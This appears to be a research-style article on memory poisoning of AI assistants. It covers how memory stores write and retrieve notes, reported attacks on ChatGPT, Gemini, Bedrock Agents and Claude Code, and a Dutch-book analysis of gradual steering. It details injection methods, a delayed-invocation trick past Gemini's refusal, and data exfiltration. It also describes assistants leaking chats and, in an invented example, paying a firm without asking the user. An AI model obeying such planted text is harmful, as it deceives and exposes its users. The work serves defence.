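# Gradually steering a language model's stored beliefs through planted memories

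## How an assistant with memory stores and reuses what it is told

Many AI assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. The notes let an assistant pick up a project where the user left it, or leave the meat out of a recipe for someone who mentioned months ago that they are vegetarian. But an adversary who plants a false note can influence later conversations without taking part in them. One who plants several over weeks may be able to shift what the assistant treats as true, in steps too small for anyone to notice. Security researchers call the planting of such notes memory poisoning. They disagree about how well it works and what sort of problem it is, and it is hard to follow their disagreement without knowing how assistants create, store and use the notes.

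### From a blank start to a store

A large language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, takes in text and produces a continuation. Training sets its internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary conversation does not change them, so nothing a user types stays in the model itself. Anthropic's programming interface, for example, is stateless by default, meaning that a program has to send the full conversation again with every request. A chat feels continuous only because the software around the model keeps re-sending it. When the user opens a new chat, the software stops sending the old one, and the model starts with none of the earlier text.

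A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) does not solve this. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger window improves recall within a session, meaning one conversation or task, but its contents do not carry over to the next session by themselves. Something outside the model has to store them. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one such store for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The store is a directory of text documents that the agent reads and edits with the same tools it uses for any other file.

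A model connected to a store of this kind is called a memory-augmented model. The store changes the model's input text but not its weights, so anyone who can influence that text can also influence the answers.

### Write, retrieve, use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks on these assistants, reduce the process to two formulas. The first describes writing:

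M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the store as it stands before the session. U is the user's input, which consists of a request q and any document d that the user attaches or links to. W is the writing mechanism: it takes the input and the existing store and returns a set of new entries, possibly an empty one. The sign ∪ stands for union, so the new entries simply join the old ones, and M' is the enlarged store. The second formula describes a later session:

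y = G(U', R(U', M'))

Here U' is the new input, and R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects the entries in M' that seem relevant to U'. G is the model, which generates the response y from the new input and the retrieved entries. The document d appears only in the first formula. It is gone by the later session, so it can affect y only through what W produced from it.

A planted memory therefore has to get through three stages. W must store it, R must return it for a later request, and G must produce a different answer or action because of it. Pulipaka and colleagues count an attack as successful end to end only when all three happen. Suppose, for illustration, that W stores a planted memory 80% of the time, R returns a stored one for half of later requests, and the memory changes half of the responses to those requests. The attack then succeeds 20% of the time. A high success rate at a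 single stage can therefore mislead, and Lin and colleagues give this caution about the results of *Hidden in Memory*.

The union sign is a simplification, since real systems also merge, rewrite and drop entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned information through five memory systems, uses a looser rule, which can be written as M_t = Update(M_{t−1}, τ_t). Here M_t is the store after session t, which the system produces from the previous store and τ_t, the record of the session. Merging can remove a planted entry's original wording but keep its content, so that a search for the wording finds nothing. Because the record includes the assistant's actions and answers, the system also draws on these when it next updates the store.

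### How designs differ

In some products the model saves notes during the conversation by calling a memory tool. ChatGPT's memory worked this way when it launched in April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that this early version depended on strong cues, such as a direct request to remember something. Claude now saves notes by topic while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If users can see when a note is saved, they have some chance to catch a bad one. The 2024 version of ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" label above the response, and *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, recommends that users click on it and check what was saved.

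Other products use a separate program, a memory manager, to read the conversation and extract what seems worth keeping. Mem0, one of the systems in *MemoryDojo*, works this way. Amazon's Bedrock Agents are similar. A model summarises each session once it closes or times out, and the summary is added to the agent's instructions in later sessions, according to *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that builds memory from many past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory on top of that process. Anthropic has moved the other way, from a version of Claude's memory that refreshed a summary every 24 hours to one that writes during the chat.

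It is unclear which arrangement is safer. Pulipaka and colleagues object to delayed writing because the hostile text is already in the conversation by the time the manager runs, so the manager can't check it as it arrives. But in their experiments, the external manager stored planted entries less often than models with a memory tool did.

Assistants vary as much in how they retrieve memories as in how they write them. The simplest method puts every entry in the model's context. Embrace The Red found ChatGPT's saved memories listed at the end of the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation. With this method, a planted entry reaches the model in every conversation without having to be selected. But the method works only while the store is small. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* notes that one user's emails and photos often exceed the context window by orders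 of magnitude, so a system that draws on them has to select which ones to include.

The system can select entries by similarity. An embedding model turns each entry and each new request into a long list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists, and the system returns the few entries closest to the request. Alternatively, a second model reads the request and picks the entries. Under either method, a false note about booking firms is usually retrieved when the user asks about flights but not when the user asks about recipes. Pulipaka and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between related and unrelated requests.

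Deleting a chat does not by itself delete a memory saved from it, according to Anthropic and to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Someone who regrets opening a suspicious page and deletes the chat may therefore leave the planted memory in place.

### What an adversary can plant, and from where

A planted memory may be a false record of an event or fact, such as a note that a certain website is the official one or that a certain method worked last time. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent retrieves invented records of past successes and reuses the methods they describe to do a task.

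It may instead be an entry in the user profile, the set of stored statements about the user's preferences, job and habits. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email containing the false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a particular address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference may go on to leak all of them. Profile entries are also hard to check. An assistant can look up whether a hotel exists, but only the user can confirm that she likes it, and the assistant keeps such entries so that it can act on them without asking again.

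The adversary can also place a document in a retrieval store, a collection of files or past records that the system searches for passages to give the model. This completes the write stage without the assistant having to save a misleading note, so only retrieval and use remain. Personal assistants have begun to use such stores. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on a user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail, and strangers can put text into an inbox by sending an email.

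The adversary in *Hidden in Memory* has no access to the model's weights, the system prompt, or the mechanisms for writing and retrieval. It can neither read the store nor write to it directly, and it is absent from the later session. It controls only d, the outside material that the user brings in, such as a web page, a shared document, an email or a code repository. It uses indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model treats them as if its user had given them. Yang and colleagues limit their adversary further, to a single addition to a single tool result. The attacks that Lin and colleagues survey include stronger adversaries, some of which can write to the collection itself while others can talk to the agent as an ordinary user would. At least one vendor shares the basic worry, since Anthropic warns developers that an injection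 could write to a store and that later sessions would read the result "as trusted memory".

To steer beliefs gradually by planting memories across many sessions, an adversary needs repeated access to the same user's assistant, perhaps through a newsletter or a shared folder. Without that access, the adversary must rely on a single planted memory that the assistant's later notes expand. *Hidden in Memory* and *MemoryDojo* both model a single exposure, so their results apply directly only to a single planted memory.

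### Three sessions with a travel assistant

In an invented example, Ana uses a travel assistant with a memory manager and similarity search. She has never heard of Norvane, a booking firm.

In the first session, Ana asks the assistant to summarise an online guide to Lisbon. The page contains text hidden from human readers and aimed at whatever program writes the memories. The summary is accurate and does not mention Norvane. After the session, the memory manager adds the entry "Ana is considering Norvane for her bookings."

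Two weeks later Ana asks for hotel prices in Porto. The entry is about bookings, so the search returns it, and the assistant puts Norvane's price at the top of the list. Ana reads the list and leaves without comment. The manager records that Ana compares hotels through Norvane. This new entry comes from the assistant's own behaviour, without any further action by the adversary.

In the third session Ana asks for a flight to Madrid on Friday. The search returns both entries, which seem to confirm each other although both derive from the same page. The assistant books through Norvane without asking her and gives the firm her card and passport details. If she asked which firm she normally uses, the assistant would name Norvane as her trusted provider.

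Parts of this example resemble documented cases. Unit 42 built a travel chatbot for its demonstration, and the session in which the memory was planted also looked normal to the user. Lin and colleagues found in an experiment that stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, which is roughly what happens to Ana's supposed interest in Norvane. Microsoft (2026) found companies with a similar motive, which hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that assistants would remember them as trusted sources. Still, the example is a best case for the adversary. The manager might have ignored the hidden text, Ana might have asked what Norvane was, and a more careful assistant would have checked with her before paying.

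### What "belief" means

It is natural to describe the assistant as believing, by the end, that Norvane is Ana's provider. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, give that word a meaning that requires no theory of what goes on inside the model. They look at two things anyone can observe. A stated belief is the model's answer y to a question x about what it holds true or right. Behaviour is its choice of an action a, where the action implies a stance, as the choice of a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. A belief shift is then a change in the probabilities of the answers once some text c has accumulated:

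p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

The symbol ∅ means that no text has accumulated, and replacing y with a gives the formula for actions. In a memory-augmented model, c is the retrieved entries. Ana's assistant shifts in both its answers and its actions, since it names Norvane when she asks and pays Norvane when she does not. Geng and colleagues found that the two often shifted by different amounts.

The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both an assistant that only reads out a false note, as a clerk reads from a file, and one that holds a conviction in some richer sense. Geng and colleagues say in a footnote that a model's internal beliefs need not match its answers or actions, just as people's don't always, and they leave open what the model believes internally. The difference hardly matters for Ana's money, but it may matter for the remedy, because a false note is easier to correct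 than a conviction.

There are three competing views of the threat. The first is that planted memories exploit the way beliefs build on earlier beliefs, so an assistant can weigh each new entry sensibly and still reach a conclusion it would have rejected if all the entries had arrived at once. The second is that planted memories are prompt injection that outlasts the session, and that the flaw is letting outside text into a store the assistant trusts in later sessions. The third is that the danger is overstated, because a planted memory has to be saved, retrieved and used despite the product's working defences, and the user can read and delete it.

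## Attacks on commercial assistants reported since 2024

All three views have to explain the same reported attacks. Most are demonstrations in which a researcher attacks their own account, shows that the assistant saved a false memory, and tells the vendor. The main exception is a set of links that Microsoft found in early 2026. Ordinary companies had aimed these links at ordinary users.

### ChatGPT in 2024

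Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after its launch. In May 2024 he reported to OpenAI that third-party text could cause ChatGPT to save memories. He tried placing the text in an uploaded image, a web page that ChatGPT browsed, and a Google document that ChatGPT opened through a connected account. The image and the document worked. With the web page, ChatGPT at first refused to call the memory tool, but Rehberger could sometimes get past this by having it use a different tool first. He concluded that OpenAI had no fixed rule against saving memories after browsing, and that the protection probably depended on a model's judgement.

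The false entries were deliberately absurd. PC Perspective's *OpenAI’s Long Term Memory Can Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2024) reports that they led ChatGPT to answer Rehberger's later questions as if he were a 102-year-old flat-earther from the Matrix. Such entries are useful in a demonstration because nobody could mistake them for something the user had said. But a user who checked the list of memories would also spot them at once, so the case gives little idea of how long a plausible entry would go unnoticed.

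Each bullet point in Rehberger's file became a separate memory, so a single document could plant dozens of them. He could also make ChatGPT delete every memory it had. OpenAI closed his report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because an outsider was changing data in the user's profile that would affect all later conversations.

In June he sent OpenAI a more serious version, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory was an instruction that made ChatGPT display an invisible image from the adversary's server with every reply. ChatGPT wrote the user's latest message into the image's web address, so when the app requested the image, the adversary could read the message in the server's records. Because ChatGPT included saved memories in every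 conversation, one visit to a hostile page was enough to leak all later chats.

Rehberger had reported the image trick to OpenAI in April 2023, and in December 2023 the company added a check for unsafe addresses to the web version of ChatGPT. The Mac app came out later without that check, and OpenAI fixed it in September 2024. The fix closed this way of sending data out, but websites and documents could still write memories, as Rehberger pointed out at the time. A false entry could therefore still distort the answers a user received. OpenAI had fixed only the leak, although PC Perspective described the company as having changed its mind.

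### Gemini in 2025

Rehberger then attacked Google's Gemini, which offered saved memories to paying subscribers. Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while it was reading outside material. He got around this by delaying the save until the user's next message, as he described in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. A user asks Gemini to summarise a document. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end its summary with a friendly question and an instruction to save certain facts if the user gives an ordinary short reply. When the user replies, Gemini treats the reply as the user's own request to save them. In the demonstration, Gemini stored a false nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the Earth is flat. When Rehberger later asked for his age, Gemini answered 102.

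Google rated the likelihood and the impact as low. According to Fudzilla, it told Ars Technica that an adversary would have to trick the user into summarising a hostile document and then into triggering the stored instruction. It added that memory had a limited effect on a session and that the method did not scale. Gemini also showed a notice whenever it saved a memory, so an attentive user could catch the entry. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be rare but argued the effect on one person could still be significant. He also thought getting a user to reply to a friendly question was probably not difficult.

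Google had earlier handled Gemini much as OpenAI handled ChatGPT. Techzine reports that Google had restricted Gemini's display of links after attacks used them to leak data. Since that left no known way to get data out, Google did nothing more about delayed instructions. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the memory case as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because researchers had shown it only under controlled conditions. The entry, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, is AI-generated.

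A larger study of Gemini followed in August 2025. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) examined what it calls promptware, prompts that work like malicious software. It sets out 14 scenarios, most of which start with an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation or an email. One makes Gemini open a window in the user's home, and another makes it start a video call. The study includes long-term memory poisoning among its threats but contains no new demonstration of it, relying on Rehberger's result for Gemini's saved information.

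The researchers rated this threat low, the lowest rating among the 14. Their method combines likelihood with impact. They judged the attack very likely to be practical, since an adversary needs only a laptop, moderate skill and the victim's email address. The low rating therefore comes entirely from the impact score. They call the psychological effect of disinformation minor in the text but score it as negligible in the summary table. Under their matrix, a minor impact would have made the risk medium, the same as spam. The method also scores the harm a given outcome does to a user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, but it doesn't measure how long a false memory keeps influencing advice.

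Google learned of the findings in February 2025 and responded more actively than it had to Rehberger. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google did not mention saved information specifically in its statement. Nassi and colleagues had suggested stopping Gemini from updating saved information once it had used a tool that brought in outside data.

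### Demonstrations from late 2025

Unit 42 published its travel chatbot experiment in October 2025. Its researchers built the bot on Amazon's Bedrock Agents, with an Amazon model, the default settings for summarising sessions and a separate memory for each user. A user gave the bot a link to a hostile page that imitated the format of the summarising program's input. The model that wrote the summary mistook part of the page for its own instructions and stored them. When the user returned some days later to book a trip, the bot made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the adversary's server through its tool for reading web pages.

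Unit 42 had left off Bedrock's Guardrails, which are optional filters that include one for prompt attacks. Amazon replied that enabling them provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that the platform's built-in defences can stop this particular attack and said that the flaw was not in Bedrock itself. However, it described no test with the defences on, so its result applies to developers who leave them off.

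That same month, the browser security company LayerX reported another way to plant hidden instructions in ChatGPT's memory. A logged-in user clicks a link to a hostile page, which makes the user's browser send a request to ChatGPT. The browser automatically attaches the user's login credentials, so the request appears to come from the user. This technique, called cross-site request forgery, is much older than language models. In LayerX's demonstration, when the user later asked for a piece of software, ChatGPT included a command that fetched code from an outside server, with only a mild, easily missed warning. The flaw affected ChatGPT in any browser, but LayerX considered users of OpenAI's own browser, Atlas, more exposed because they are logged in by default. LayerX withheld the technical details, and its report includes no reply from OpenAI.

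*HackedGPT* (November 2025), by the security company Tenable, describes how an attacker can plant memories in ChatGPT through ordinary web browsing. As a safeguard, OpenAI has a separate model, SearchGPT, read web pages without access to the user's memories, but ChatGPT still reads SearchGPT's answer. Tenable left a comment under a blog post instructing SearchGPT to include a second instruction in its summary. ChatGPT followed that second instruction and saved a memory that made it leak private information in every later reply. An attacker could leave similar comments on popular sites and wait for readers to ask for a summary, without knowing who the victims will be.

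Tenable sent OpenAI a full report in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists six requests for an update between January and March 2025, records no replies, and describes the weakness as unpatched. By November 2025, the two companies had worked together to fix some of the weaknesses Tenable found. Several of Tenable's demonstrations still worked on GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, but the one Tenable published of memory injection used the older GPT-4o.

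In January 2026, the security company Radware described another gap in ChatGPT under the name *ZombieAgent*. OpenAI had tried to keep memory apart from connected services such as Gmail by blocking memory in any chat that had already used one. But ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected service afterwards, and it could still write to memory from a shared file. Radware used a shared file to store two standing rules. The first made ChatGPT look for a certain email from the adversary before each answer and follow the instructions in it, so the instructions themselves did not have to be in memory. The second made ChatGPT save any sensitive information that the user mentioned. In a separate test, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

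### Companies that planted their own recommendations

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant promotional claims in the memories of real users' AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law, software and recipes, and one of the companies sold security products. Microsoft found that all of them were legitimate businesses, not hackers or scammers. It named the practice AI recommendation poisoning, by analogy with the tricks websites use to climb search rankings.

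Most major assistants accept links that open a new chat with a message already filled in. Tenable had warned about this feature in ChatGPT three months earlier, because ChatGPT submits the message automatically. The companies put these links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their own pages, and some also emailed them. Readers who clicked got a summary, but the message also included a request to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the first choice for some subject. The links pointed to assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

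Many of the companies asked only to be remembered as a good source to cite. The most aggressive supplied whole passages of marketing copy, with product features and selling points. Several requests concerned health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do real damage, and one promoted a web address that readers could easily confuse with a well-known site's. Users would find these claims much harder to notice in a list of memories than Rehberger's flat-Earth memory. A user who had read a company's blog might even think she had asked the assistant to remember it.

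The delivery route also differs. In most of the demonstrations, the instruction sits in a document or web page, and the assistant could in principle recognise that the user did not write it. A pre-filled link delivers the instruction as the user's own message. *Hidden in Memory* includes a defensive prompt that lets a model save a memory only when the request appears in text that the user typed. A model that followed this rule could still save the entry, because it has no obvious way to tell a typed message from one that a link filled in. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote about an adversary who controls outside documents, so pre-filled links were outside their scope. Microsoft advises users to inspect links before they click.

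Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a package called CiteMET and several plugins, that give website owners ready-made code for the buttons. Their makers promote them as a way to grow a site's presence in AI memory. Each company accounted for fewer than two prompts on average, which looks more like many marketers using the same tools than one coordinated campaign. An attacker who installs one of these plugins needs almost no skill, whereas Rehberger had to experiment to get past ChatGPT's defences.

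The figure of 50 is a count of different prompts, so it does not show how many people received or clicked the links, how many assistants saved the claim, or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It demonstrated the full write stage once, with an invented website and an unnamed assistant. After a click, the site appeared among the assistant's stored memories as a trusted source. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a finance chief signing a large contract because of a button clicked weeks earlier, are hypothetical. The study provides good evidence that companies try to plant memories, but little evidence about how often they succeed.

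Microsoft warns that a fairly harmless planted memory could make a later attack more effective. Many of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative may give extra weight to whatever strangers write there, including hostile instructions. Microsoft does not report a case of this.

Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is also one of the affected vendors. It says that Copilot filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, lets users view and delete memories, and monitors for new attacks. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft gives no responses from the other vendors.

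### Later cases in 2026

Researchers at Cisco attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, through the software packages that programmers install. Claude Code stores its memories in ordinary files on the user's computer. A package can run a script during installation, and Cisco's script rewrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed the user's settings so that the memory feature would switch back on if the user turned it off. The attack worked only if the user asked Claude Code to set up a project and then approved the installation. Unlike the attacks through documents, this one did not require the model to save anything, because the script wrote to the files directly.

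When Cisco asked the poisoned assistant where to keep the key to an online service, it recommended storing the key in shared code, which programmers should never do. It also advised against the safer methods and gave no warning. At the time, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as high-authority instructions. After Cisco's report, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Anthropic also said that it treats the person using the machine as fully trusted, and that this person is responsible for checking the packages they install. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, describes the method as already fixed.

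The security company Forcepoint also published a scenario close to Ana's, in which hidden text on a web page leads a travel assistant to recommend a particular firm a month later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* presents this as a threat model, and IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes it as a proof of concept. Neither article names a commercial product that Forcepoint attacked, so the scenario doesn't add a vendor to the list.

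### How many of the attacks were gradual

Nine cases remain after excluding the Forcepoint scenario and the Gemini study that relied on Rehberger's result. The table sorts them by what the victim had to do for the first planted entry to reach the assistant's memory.

| Reported by | Product | What the victim did | What the adversary planted | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red, May 2024 | ChatGPT | Opened one document, image or web page | False facts about the user | Demonstration |
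| Embrace The Red, September 2024 | ChatGPT for Mac | Opened one web page or document | Instruction to leak later chats | Demonstration |
| Embrace The Red, February 2025 | Gemini | Summarised one document and replied once | False facts about the user | Demonstration |
| Unit 42, October 2025 | Bedrock Agents | Submitted one link | Instruction to leak later sessions | Demonstration |
| LayerX, October 2025 | ChatGPT | Clicked one link | Instruction to add hostile code | Demonstration |
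| Tenable, November 2025 | ChatGPT | Asked about one web page | Instruction to leak private data | Demonstration |
| Radware, January 2026 | ChatGPT | Shared one file | Two standing rules | Demonstration |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Several assistants | Clicked one link | Claim that a company is trustworthy | Real use, success rate unknown |
| Cisco, by April 2026 | Claude Code | Approved one installation | Insecure programming advice | Demonstration |

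None of the nine attacks was gradual. Three involved several entries or files (Rehberger's dozens of false facts, Radware's two rules and Cisco's rewritten project files), but in each the adversary planted everything at once. Radware's attack comes closest, since its second rule made ChatGPT keep adding entries in later sessions. However, those entries recorded what the user had really said and did not build up a false belief. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested production web interfaces, again with a single exposure.

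Gradual attacks may still work. A researcher who wants a vendor to fix a flaw has good reason to choose the fastest demonstration, and a slow attack on real users would be harder to detect. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes one specialist who says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. Another, Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight, expects them to move towards small influences spread over many interactions. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, including a similar method called "slow drift", which was one of four attack types. Checks that looked at one step at a time could miss the drift until its effects appeared in later interactions.

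## The view that planted memories exploit how beliefs are updated

On the first of the three views, an adversary has reason to spread an attack over many sessions because five small notes can do something that one large note cannot. This is because an assistant with memory saves the result of each small adjustment but not the conversation that led to it.

The view draws on several literatures, but no one writing in them applies the work to planted memories. In the 1970s the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller set out an argument for one way of updating beliefs in light of what a person has learned. Philosophers call this subject diachronic updating. Bas van Fraassen added a rule about trusting one's own future beliefs. In 2026 researchers at Oxford worked out how much a bookmaker could take from someone who breaks rules of this kind, and two other groups found that language models often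 state probabilities that a bookmaker could exploit. The last point, from work on forgotten evidence, is that a belief can look better founded once its holder forgets where it came from.

A sound reasoner never expects its beliefs to drift in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have changed them. Nothing makes a model with a memory store update this way, so an adversary who learns how the model updates can choose a series of entries, each acceptable when it arrives, that lead the model to a conclusion it had no good reason to reach. This has the same structure as a Dutch book, a set of bets that a bettor accepts as fair individually but that together guarantee the bettor a loss.

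### Two rules for changing one's mind

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences. On learning E, and nothing else, a person's new credence in a claim H should equal the old credence in H on the supposition of E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

Suppose Ana's travel assistant has a credence of 0.30 that Norvane is a genuine booking firm. It assigns a 0.50 chance to the next session containing a favourable note about Norvane. Genuine firms attract such notes more often than fake ones do, so the assistant puts the chance that Norvane is genuine at 0.40 if the note appears and 0.20 if it doesn't. Conditionalization requires the assistant to adopt the corresponding figure once it learns whether the note appeared.

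Under this rule, it makes no difference whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. Someone who learns one fact on Monday and another on Friday ends with the same credence as someone who learns both on Friday. This is a difficulty for the view, because an assistant that conditionalized and kept everything it learned could never be led by small steps to a conclusion it would have rejected if it had received all the evidence at once. Planting memories gradually can therefore help an attacker only if there is a fault in how the assistant updates or in what its memory store keeps.

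Van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984. It concerns what a person should think now about the beliefs she will have later:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

If she learns that she will be 80% confident of rain tomorrow morning, she should be 80% confident already. So her present credence should be an average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The assistant satisfies this, since half of 0.40 plus half of 0.20 is 0.30. Someone who plans to conditionalize on whatever she learns will normally satisfy it too.

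### What a bookmaker can take

Lewis wrote the best-known argument for conditionalization in 1972 as a course handout, and Teller published it the next year with Lewis's permission. In the introduction to *Why conditionalize?* (online edition, 2010), Lewis recalls that he thought the argument was already well known but couldn't find it in print. The argument concerns a bettor who responds to evidence by some fixed rule other than conditionalization. A bookmaker who knows the rule, but otherwise knows nothing the bettor doesn't, can offer bets at two different times that the bettor considers fair when offered but that together lose the bettor money whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a diachronic Dutch book.

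Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, extend the argument to anything that makes predictions and updates them, whether or not it uses probability theory inside. Let Y be the thing to predict and Z the observations that will arrive before the next prediction. P_Y is the model's present prediction of Y, and P_Z is what it now expects Z to be. After seeing particular observations z, it will make a new prediction, P_Y^z. The average of these later predictions, weighted by how likely the model thinks each z is, is

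Q_Y = E[P_Y^Z], with Z drawn from P_Z

The model is coherent over time when P_Y = Q_Y, meaning its present prediction equals the average prediction it expects to make after the update.

Now suppose that the assistant overreacts to good news. If the favourable note comes, it will jump to 0.70 instead of 0.40, and if no note comes it will fall to 0.20 as before. Its expected later credence is then 0.45, although its present credence is 0.30. Reason and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes-or-no claim this is simply the difference between the two credences, so D = 0.15. They prove that the largest share of the bettor's wealth that a bookmaker can be certain of taking is

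D / (1 + D) = 0.15 / 1.15 ≈ 13%

The table follows the bets for an assistant that starts with €100, with amounts rounded to the nearest euro.

| When | What the assistant does | Effect on its money |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Buys a ticket that pays €87 if Norvane is fake, for 70% of €87 | −€61 |
| Today | Sells a promise to pay, next session, €87 times its credence by then that Norvane is fake, for 55% of €87 | +€48 |
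| Next session | Pays what it promised, and sells for the same sum a ticket that pays €87 if Norvane is fake | €0 |
| When the truth comes out | Collects on the first ticket and pays out on the second, or does neither | €0 |

The prices of 70% and 55% are the assistant's present credence that Norvane is fake and the credence it expects to have later. In the next session, keeping the promise costs the assistant €26 if the note has come and €70 if it hasn't, but either way it immediately earns the same sum back by selling the second ticket. It ends with €87 whether or not Norvane is genuine. The stake can't be higher because Reason and colleagues require the bettor to hold enough money to cover everything it has sold, and after losing €13 the assistant can cover only €87.

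The bookmaker can do this knowing only the assistant's predictions and how it tends to update them, without any information about Norvane. This is why the result appeals to anyone looking for a theory of gradual steering. Reason and colleagues also point out that a model can be coherent about one subject, after one history, and incoherent about another, so coherence about hotel prices doesn't guarantee coherence about which firms to trust.

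However, the result concerns only whether a model's predictions fit together, and an incoherent model can still predict accurately. In experiments on choosing which data to collect, Reason and colleagues found that incoherence often changed the choice, but how much harm the change did depended mainly on the model's accuracy. They therefore treat incoherence as a sign of a possible problem, not as proof of one.

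### Tests of language models

Two studies from 2026 looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models state. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models 14 questions each, in separate sessions, about whether a stock's return the next day would fall in a given range. The ranges overlapped, so the probabilities of some should have added up to those of others. In one case, two neighbouring ranges got probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the combined range got 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against each model, which ranged from about 0.2 cents per euro staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy.

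They also added a short personal note to the question and tested its effect on GPT-OSS-120B. Some notes were irrelevant to the stock, such as a remark that the asker's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the answers less coherent. The worst were an amateur's gut feeling that the probability was about 70% and a statement that the asker felt optimistic, and irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold. A user profile puts similar remarks in front of a model, though this experiment involved no stored memories. The measure also shows only that a model's answers became less coherent, not which way they moved, and incoherence is less useful to an adversary than shifting a particular answer to a chosen value.

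In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the answers models gave in separate conversations with those they gave in a single one. They used forecasting questions about politics, economics and other events to test whether the models followed three rules. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, a narrow event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. They tested three models on 30 scenarios each. In separate conversations, the models broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30.

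Andrews and Sarkar similarly found that the incoherence almost disappeared when they put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query. These models can evidently keep their probabilities consistent when their other answers are in context. The inconsistency arises between sessions, and a memory store carries information from one session to the next. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing science should keep an explicit record of their beliefs across conversations. Such a record should make an assistant more consistent, but an adversary could also write to it.

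These tests support the view less than they seem to, because every bet in them concerns beliefs held at a single time. A model could pass them all and still violate P_Y = Q_Y, or fail them all in ways unrelated to updating. A 2024 study by Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes is more relevant. Reason and colleagues cite it as showing that language models depart from coherence over time when they learn from examples in their context.

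Filbry and colleagues tested updating itself by comparing models with an exact Bayesian reasoner. The models played Twenty Questions about animals and, in a second task, identified invented proteins from a series of measurements, with all the relevant probabilities written out for them. Models that answered without first reasoning in writing ended, on average, with over 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than the exact reasoner. With reasoning turned on, the best models matched it on the simpler version of the protein task. On a harder version, where the sums have no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian reasoner only when it could run code.

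So poor arithmetic is a weak basis for the view, and it is getting weaker as models improve. But in the protein task, the model saw every past measurement each time it updated, and it was told correctly how much weight each deserved. An assistant that starts a new session with a few one-line notes has neither the full record nor guidance on how to weigh it.

### One page, five notes

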